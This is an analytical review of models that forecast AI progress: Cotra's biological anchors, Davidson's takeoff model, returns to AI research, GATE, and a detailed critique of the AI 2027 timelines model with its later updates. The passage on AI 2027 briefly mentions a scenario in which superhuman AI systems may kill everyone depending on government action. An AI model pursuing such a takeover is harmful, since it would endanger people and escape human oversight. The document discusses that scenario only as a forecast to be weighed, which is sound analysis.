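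The duty to be clear about a model's purpose is harder to apply when the purpose is to change what people do. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest that scientific assessment should make room for goals other than knowledge. Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues go further and propose that changing behavior can sometimes be a purpose of a model in its own right. *Performative paternalism* reports that they compare this to a doctor warning a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. The doctor may not know whether the patient will change, but has done well if the warning works.

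Winsberg rejects this as a standard for models that inform policy. Changing people's behavior usually has drawbacks, and governments need accurate models to judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Someone who builds a model to frighten people into staying at home has already decided that they should, so the model can't also justify that decision. The comparison with the doctor supports Winsberg more than it may seem to, because we approve of the warning on the assumption that the patient is in danger. We would think less of a doctor who invented the danger.

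### When the makers don't know the users

All of this assumes that somebody knows what the model is for, which is often untrue of data models. These are the corrected and tidied versions of raw observations that scientists work with, such as a record of ancient temperatures reconstructed from tree rings and ice cores. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, hold that we should judge data, like other models, by whether they are adequate for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the people who produce data and the people who use them may be so far apart that this standard becomes a poor guide. Wallis's example comes from research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on a body.

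Suppose a laboratory reads fragments of bacterial DNA from people's guts, groups fragments that are at least 97 per cent alike, and publishes a table of the groups. These groups may be good enough for a researcher who later wants to compare the variety of bacteria in two countries. But a doctor who wants to trace one dangerous strain may find that the laboratory has grouped it with a harmless relative. The laboratory could not have checked whether the table was adequate for these purposes, because it published the table before either person had thought of using it.

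Parker gives part of an answer by allowing evaluators to find out how accurate a model is in various respects before they consider its purposes. The laboratory could publish its grouping rule and known errors, and each user could then judge whether the groups are fine enough. Edmonds and colleagues' rule also makes users responsible for this judgment, since each has a new purpose. But this works only if users can understand how the laboratory made the table, and a doctor who has downloaded a file of bacterial counts may not know that there was a grouping rule.

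## What have models of computing power and research returns taught about AI progress?

People who model AI progress have usually said what they want their models to do. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, summarises the report in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that would bring about a qualitatively different future, and he has in mind systems that could do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

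When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that she had worked mostly on the framework's structure and that its numbers were "very much in flux".

### From brains to dates

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020, and then when someone could afford that much. The report measures computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. AI systems learn through training, which is a vast amount of trial and error. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

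Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The most important ones assume a network about ten times the size of the human brain. The computation needed for training then depends on how long each practice task lasts. If the network always runs at the same speed, a million tries at a one-hour task take 3,600 times as much computation as a million tries at a one-second task. Another anchor, which is far higher, is the total computation done by the brains of all the animals that ever lived. Cotra gave each anchor a weight. She reserved 10 per cent of the total weight for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*.

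Three trends make a given training run more affordable over time: computing gets cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms need fewer FLOPs for the same result. Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute. Suppose a transformative system needs 10³⁵ FLOPs with 2020 methods, which is 10¹² times as many as GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold every year, somebody can afford the system after

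12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

or in about 2042. Cotra's own calculation was more elaborate. It spread probability over many possible requirements and let growth slow in later decades. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that it gave a probability of about 15 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. With more aggressive assumptions the median was 2040, and with more conservative ones it was 2090, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

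### A date or a bound?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argued that people should read the median as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, not as a best guess at the year. Once somebody can afford the brute-force training that Cotra costed, he reasoned, developers will use either that method or a cheaper one. He granted that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute force. The calculation also leaves out obstacles other than computing power, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data.

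Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He thought the chance by 2036 was at least 10 per cent, and had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50 per cent.

The argument about routes that need less computing power gives a reason to expect transformative AI by the time computing power is plentiful, but no reason to think it won't come much sooner, because such a route could turn up at any time. So Karnofsky's doubts about 2036 had to rest on other grounds, such as how long it might take to assemble the right training data. Cotra likewise expected her model to overstate the chances in the first few years, when other obstacles would matter most, and to understate them in the distant future, when people would probably have found another route.

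### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thought the anchors carried almost no information about timing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he compares them to a forecast based on energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips clearly use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

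The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec extrapolated the hardware very well, but he had no way to predict what researchers would know by then, or how much hardware they would need given that knowledge.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that the report never assumed developers would use the methods of 2020, only that those methods would eventually be good enough. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and doubted that they would be. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, the date when enough computing power becomes affordable does not set a latest date for transformative AI, because scaling up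 those methods would not produce it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, looked back at the dispute. By then AI had improved enormously, mostly through more computation, and no new paradigm had replaced the neural networks of 2020. That is good evidence for Karnofsky on the point that mattered most to the bound. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had expected AGI sooner, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and the first seems to be happening.

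Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors themselves is harder to settle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the main difficulty is estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander finds that the most extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping them hardly changes the result. An error in the estimate matters less when effective compute grows faster. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about five years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by about three at 10.7-fold. But someone who thought the requirement could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOPs would still face a 24-year range of dates at the faster rate, so the anchors are useful only to people who already have some reason to narrow the range of requirements.

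### Which inputs were wrong?

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, mainly because she changed her mind about what AI would have to do to be transformative. She had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, and now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. For example, if developers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, an AI engineer that made their work go ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Cotra also came to think that the first transformative systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so they could train on shorter tasks that take less computing power.

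The framework had separated her assumptions well enough for her to revise them one at a time, and neither change was a response to a failed forecast.

The largest error in the original report was its forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander compares the report's inputs with later data from Epoch AI and finds that Cotra was close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to spend, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200 per cent, or a tripling each year.

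Her figure came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow problem, and assumed a halving every two to three years. Later research suggested the opposite, since efficiency improves much faster on hard problems, where researchers still have plenty to discover. Here is how much each correction matters in the simplified calculation above:

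| Algorithms, growth per year | Computation bought, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to grow by 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 22 |
| 1.7 (AlexNet rate, unadjusted) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 3.0 (Epoch AI) | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13 |
| 3.0 (Epoch AI) | 3.6 (Epoch AI) | 10.7 | 12 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for nine of the ten years. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any of the other three main parts of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that she focused on the wrong things.

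This also explains why the report did badly as a bound on how soon transformative AI might come. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date Alexander considered the current median in 2026. Cotra had varied the anchors over an enormous range, but every anchor used the same kind of estimate for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher, reviewed the model two years later and pointed out that it treated such core variables as single values instead of distributions.

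People disagree about whether the median influenced anyone's decisions. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying that views like Cotra's would govern which projects got money, and invites people to prove him wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a group of researchers at Oxford had recorded their own expectations in 2017, with a median of 2034. This shows that an influential group held shorter timelines, but not who controlled the grants. Karnofsky had written in 2021 that several people drew medians of 15 years or less from the same report, so its readers did not all settle on one date.

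### AI that helps to build AI

In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress happens at a fixed rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI contributes to that progress. As AI systems improve, they take over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. That research raises effective compute, which makes the next systems better, and the systems' success also attracts investment.

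Davidson was as interested in the speed of the transition as in its date. He estimated that effective compute would have to grow 10,000-fold between a system that could do 20 per cent of tasks and one that could do all of them. Without help from AI, that growth would take ten years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and less than four if it grew 12-fold a year.

Those are the old and new growth rates in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, in which John Crox updated the model in 2025. (Alexander's comparison has 3.6 and 10.7, but the two agree that the old rate was far too low.) Crox reports these dates for full automation of the economy:

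| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a new estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| With both changes | Late 2028 |

He then allowed for slower growth in spending and settled on roughly 2030. Alexander credits this result to Epoch AI's numbers, but they account for only about half of the change. The rest comes from Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could do 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Crox counted upwards from there and concluded that full automation needed about 2 × 10³² FLOPs of effective compute instead of 10³⁶. He admits this estimate is hard to ground in data, although he cites tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours for the same tasks.

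Crox called his scenarios highly speculative and used them to argue for preparation. He expected a few years of "crunch time" between the first serious automation and the last, and suggested drafting legislation for it in advance. The advice holds for any date in his range, from 2026 to 2035.

In Crox's central run, effective compute grows by a factor of about 10¹⁰ in the two years around full automation, and better algorithms supply more than half of that. The size of this jump depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

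### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

We can isolate the question by supposing that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of computers is fixed. Let S be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given computer, and let E be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

S = E^r

where r measures the returns to research. Better software does more research on the same computers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S.

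To double S, the researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). If r is 1.2, that is a factor of 1.78. The next doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but software that is twice as good supplies effort twice as fast. The time needed changes by a factor of 1.78/2, or 0.89. In general, each doubling takes

2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The threshold is at r = 1. These are the results if the first doubling takes a year:

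| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 25 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits. The acceleration is fairly gradual when r is just above the threshold, so a thousandfold improvement in months would need a much faster first doubling or a much higher r.

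Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI published central estimates of about 0.8 for a chess program, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. In a 2025 study of an explosion driven by software alone, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose a company's algorithms improve threefold a year while its staff doubles and its computing power for experiments grows fourfold. If only staff count, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, which implies an explosion. If only computing power counts, r is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8, which implies a slowdown.

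### When research needs computers as well as ideas

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of computers can run only so many tests. One reader raised this objection to Cotra's 2022 update, arguing that two of the results that had made progress look so fast came from fairly simple techniques and massive computation, and that removing the human researchers would not have made the computers any faster.

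Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that effort accumulates in proportion to the square root of each. When S doubles and the number of computers is fixed, effort accumulates only 1.41 times as fast. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78/1.41, or 1.26, times as long as the last, so there is no explosion unless r exceeds 2.

Progress still speeds up, though less, if companies keep buying computers. Suppose the number of computers doubles every year, allowing companies to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Software then settles into improving about eightfold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold if a human staff of constant size replaced the AI researchers. So with the changed model structure, automating research still speeds up progress, but progress no longer keeps accelerating without more computers.

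*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and makes computing power for experiments the input to algorithmic progress. It forecasts AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the systems complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. In this model, slower growth in computing power must slow the time horizon's growth too. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion from software alone. The results therefore aren't evidence against such an explosion. Likewise, a run of Davidson's model that sets r to 1.2 and assumes no need for experiments isn't evidence for one.

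The models have shown that the disagreement is about how well thinking can replace experiments, so evidence would have to come from measuring that. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to do so in 2025 with data on four AI companies, but two reasonable versions of their model gave opposite answers. Researchers and computing power were good substitutes in one version, but each was of little use without the other in the version that allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems. AI companies may be able to settle the question by watching what happens as AI takes over more of their research.

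### GATE and the whole economy

Davidson's model largely takes investment as given, but companies invest more when they expect AI to be profitable. In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, a model designed to account for this. It resembles the integrated assessment models that combine models of the climate and the economy, with AI in place of the climate.

GATE has three connected parts. Money spent on chips and research increases effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output. The model then calculates how much of that output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. This calculation takes future benefits into account, so large benefits later can justify very large investments now. Under the default settings, the best level of spending on AI was far above what companies were spending at the time.

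The tasks that AI cannot yet do hold the economy back. Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks, A and B, and that its output is

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

When the workers are split evenly between A and B, then A, B and output Y all equal 1. If AI makes A practically unlimited, output rises only to 2, because B has not changed. If the workers from A then move to B, output rises to 4. How much an economy gains from partial automation therefore depends on how easily people can change jobs.

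Once AI can do every task, the size of the human population no longer limits growth. A factory owner who doubles the machines but can't find more workers gets much less than double the output. If chips can do the workers' jobs, the owner can double both machines and labor, which doubles the output, and use the profits to buy more of each. This makes growth accelerate even if software research has poor returns (r of 1 or less).

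Epoch AI's researchers offer GATE for exploring the broad dynamics of automation and warn against treating its output as precise forecasts. That warning seems right, and it also applies to the model's recommended level of investment. A planner who is certain that AI will automate everything should spend enormous sums on it, but no real investor has that certainty. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions make growth accelerate. Its agreement with Davidson's model is weaker support than it may seem, because both assume that enough effective compute will automate any task. If some jobs need a human for other reasons, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature, both models are wrong in the same direction.

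### What did people measure because of these models?

Epoch AI's figures were the main reason anyone could correct Cotra's and Davidson's models, so the models would deserve credit if they had led to those measurements. The evidence that they did is mixed. *Announcing Epoch* (2022) describes a dataset on the computation used to train AI systems and a later series of articles on timeline models, beginning with Cotra's. OpenAI had also published a similar trend in training computation in 2018, two years before Cotra's report, so people would probably have collected data on computing power anyway.

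The case that models prompted research is stronger for algorithmic progress. Cotra had found only two systematic attempts to measure it, and her report made clear how much depended on the answer. When she published her 2022 update, a reader asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla, one of Epoch AI's founders, that newer data suggested one year. Someone else in the discussion was interested in doing the research. Epoch AI also built the interactive version of Davidson's model, and in 2024 its researchers published a study of algorithmic progress in language models that became the standard source. This doesn't prove that the models prompted the study, but its researchers certainly knew which models depended on the measurement.

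For a while, estimates of algorithmic progress seemed to converge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates, from different sources, that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a three- or fourfold improvement each year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year in systems from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and includes refinements made after the main training.

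A developer can catch up by training a small system on a larger one's answers, but this does little to help the larger one advance. The higher figure is therefore the right one for estimating how soon a small company could match today's best system. Using it in Cotra's model would mean assuming that the leaders can improve as easily as their imitators.

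## Was the AI 2027 timelines model a forecast, an argument for plausibility or a toy model?

Cotra and Davidson modelled the inputs to AI development, such as chips and research. The most famous timeline model since then extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, become far more capable than people and automate the economy within a year or two. Whether they then kill everyone depends on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks.

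The group wrote the story through many drafts and war games rather than generating it from the model, which they published alongside it to show why the date was reasonable. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before they finished. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the group had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile case, in which AI progresses faster than in about four-fifths of the futures they considered.

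### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

The model extends the trend in AI systems' time horizon, as measured by the AI testing organisation METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the horizon as the length of task that a system completes half the time. They found that it had doubled about every three and a half months in the latest year of data, twice as fast as its long-run rate. The AI 2027 modellers used a stricter threshold of 80 per cent, at which the horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025.

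Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, wanted to know when somebody would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Jurkovic thought this would happen when AI's time horizon reached a month and a half, and Lifland when it reached ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours, or ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about sixteen doublings.

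The date then depends on how long the doublings take. The modellers estimated 4.5 months for the first, with a likely range of 2.5 to 9. They gave a probability of about 40 per cent to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and another 40 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The program also sped up progress to allow for AI's growing help with research, so even its "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially. It ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the parameters at random from ranges each time, and recorded the spread of dates.

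The two forecasters' medians were 2027 and 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own numbers into the same model and got a median of 2032.

### A start of fifteen nanoseconds

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the program line by line. titotal is a blogger and computational physicist, and the most striking finding in the critique concerns the superexponential runs. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, then n doublings take

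4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. However large n becomes, the total never reaches 45. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029 wherever it begins.

A Reddit user had tested the program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. No system with that horizon could do anything at all, and it would need about 36 extra doublings just to reach 15 minutes. This is how many months each version of the curve takes to reach Jurkovic's threshold, before any help from AI:

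| Each doubling takes | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 45.0 | 206 | – |
| 5% less | 36.1 | 81.4 | 90 |
| 10% less (the model) | 29.3 | 44.6 | 45 |
| 20% less | 20.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The hopeless start delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years with exponential growth, but by only 15 months with the model's superexponential growth. In the full program, which mixes both kinds of run, the median moved to 2035 but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026.

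One can defend the curve as an approximation that only has to work for a few years. The predator-prey equations also break down when they let a population recover from a fraction of an animal. And nobody would have expected a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon to double it in 4.5 months. titotal accepts that a curve that reaches infinity isn't automatically wrong, but the test still shows which numbers determine the date. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the necessary time horizon by a factor of 80, which moves the date by less than eight months in the superexponential case. Changing the 10 per cent to 5 per cent moves it by about seven months for Jurkovic and fourteen for Lifland. Yet the original program gave that figure no range, and titotal could find no explanation for the choice of 10.

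The modellers gave a reason to expect some acceleration. They argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for AI systems, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the argument is much stronger for very long tasks, since someone who can manage a hundred-year project can probably manage a thousand-year one.

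Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a difficulty for both sides. No measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. If later doublings of the time horizon are easier, steady improvement in skill will look superexponential when plotted in hours.

### Six futures from eleven points

METR had measured only eleven AI systems. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them and could hardly tell the fits apart, but by 2030 one curve had reached infinity and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to trust, and read off when each would reach the two thresholds:

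| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves. They show that the choice of curve mattered more than the data, and the modellers had made that choice largely by intuition.

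The way the model accounted for AI's help with research also had a problem. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI research was moving about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3 and 30 per cent.

The modellers preferred a second, more complicated version of the model. It starts with the date when AI systems match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds guesses about how long it will take to overcome several further obstacles. The write-up shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program doesn't use it and takes its dates directly from each forecaster. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates, and agreed to make the difference clear.

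The graph that most people saw came from neither version. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared it online and compared new AI systems with it, but Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After checking the graph against real runs of the model, he agreed that it did not represent them. The graph was used much like one of Pfleiderer's chameleon models, except that the modellers admitted the fault, promised to correct it and awarded titotal $500.

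### What people wanted from the model

titotal has no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but objects to people treating them as rigorous research and "basing life decisions on them".

In their reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes but defended the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". A revised version of the model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still put the probability at 25 to 40 per cent, or more than 10 per cent without any built-in acceleration. They also called the model the least bad one available and said that publishing it let others see where their dates came from and build something better.

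Lifland described the aims of the whole project in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if that hypothesis is unlikely. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but it doesn't support a probability of 25 to 40 per cent, which is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

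The more modest claim, that nobody should dismiss 2027, depended on very little of the disputed modeling. One of titotal's six curves assumes that exponential growth continues at the most recent rate, and it reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027. A reader who found that assumption and threshold credible already had a reason to take 2027 seriously. The superexponential runs added less support than they seemed to, because a curve that reaches infinity by early 2029 from any starting point can't show whether the AI systems of 2025 were close to the goal.

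In the comments on titotal's essay, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should base their decisions on instead. People have to act on some view of the future, and an unstated intuition isn't automatically better than a flawed program. Epstein used to answer his sceptics similarly. JWS replied that a formal model can be worse than none, and cited Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Gregory Lewis proposed using many different models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

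Lewis's proposal seems the best of these, though somebody still has to choose the models and the weights. titotal recommended plans that hold up however AI turns out. Lifland mostly agreed, but said such plans are hard to choose without at least a rough idea of how likely different futures are. How much the probabilities matter depends on the decision. A government can draft an emergency plan for powerful AI in 2027 if it thinks that date is merely possible, but a student considering leaving university to work on AI safety before it is too late needs to know whether the chance is 3 per cent or 40.

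The published model didn't work well as a toy model either. People should be able to understand a toy model as a whole, and this one had at least nine parameters in its simpler version and about fourteen in the other. The formula 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) is a good toy model, but most of the credit for it goes to the critic who extracted it from the program.

### A model that moved away from 2027

The model changed some minds, including those of the people who made it. Lifland later wrote that his own expected date had moved earlier and then later as he worked on the model, and that Kokotajlo had moved his to 2028 in significant part because of it.

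In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the delay came from a change in the modelling, which now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

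The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. At that milestone, a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Some of the change came from new data, and some came from the group's judgment that a time horizon of one year would be enough, instead of the three years it had previously required. Three years is about 1.6 doublings more than one year, so if the horizon doubles every four months, this judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

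By August the modellers had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the model's target, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus one is doubling and extend the trend. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. The new inputs hardly changed the forecast dates.

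Other people have built on the model, as its makers hoped. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version.

### A report from inside one company

The forecasts changed sharply less than three months after the August update. METR had spent time inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

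In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The AI 2027 story reaches that level five months later. They also forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the update, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

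The new estimate did not come from their model, whose most aggressive version had given a probability of less than 4 per cent to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They then kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, and those gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher.

Filtering the runs like this is sensible if the model has the right structure, but the surprise is a reason to doubt that it does. Suppose a rival model had given the same speed-up a probability of 40 per cent. The observation would then favour the rival by ten to one, and the few surviving runs of the first model would not show what the rival implies for 2027. Lifland and colleagues recognised this problem. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. They also compared the filtered runs with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July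 2027 to mid-2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. Anthropic had probably also increased its computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress about 1.24-fold. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, they typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

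By Tadepalli's figures, AI's help at that level would speed up overall progress about 1.12-fold. Multiplying this by 1.24 gives about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be somewhat larger, so his account and METR's are compatible, but only if progress at Anthropic has accelerated less than METR's central estimate.

Even if METR is right, its report is about how soon AI could automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that this will happen sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on the returns to research and how much computing power experiments need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees that predicted dates should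 move earlier, but worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

### How the expectations compare with the measurements

The original model's starting point, a doubling time of 4.5 months, held up well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) found in August 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, or 4.4 months. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The rate had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

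METR's 50 per cent time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public systems have now reached up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR has since changed to harder tasks and the AI 2027 model used 80 per cent horizons. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the expectations of spring 2025 compare with the result as follows:

| Assumption | Growth in 20 months |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run rate, doubling every 7 months | 7-fold |
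| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22-fold |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48-fold |
| The same with AI's help, on Jurkovic's numbers | 1,000-fold by mid-2026 |
| Measured | About 27-fold |

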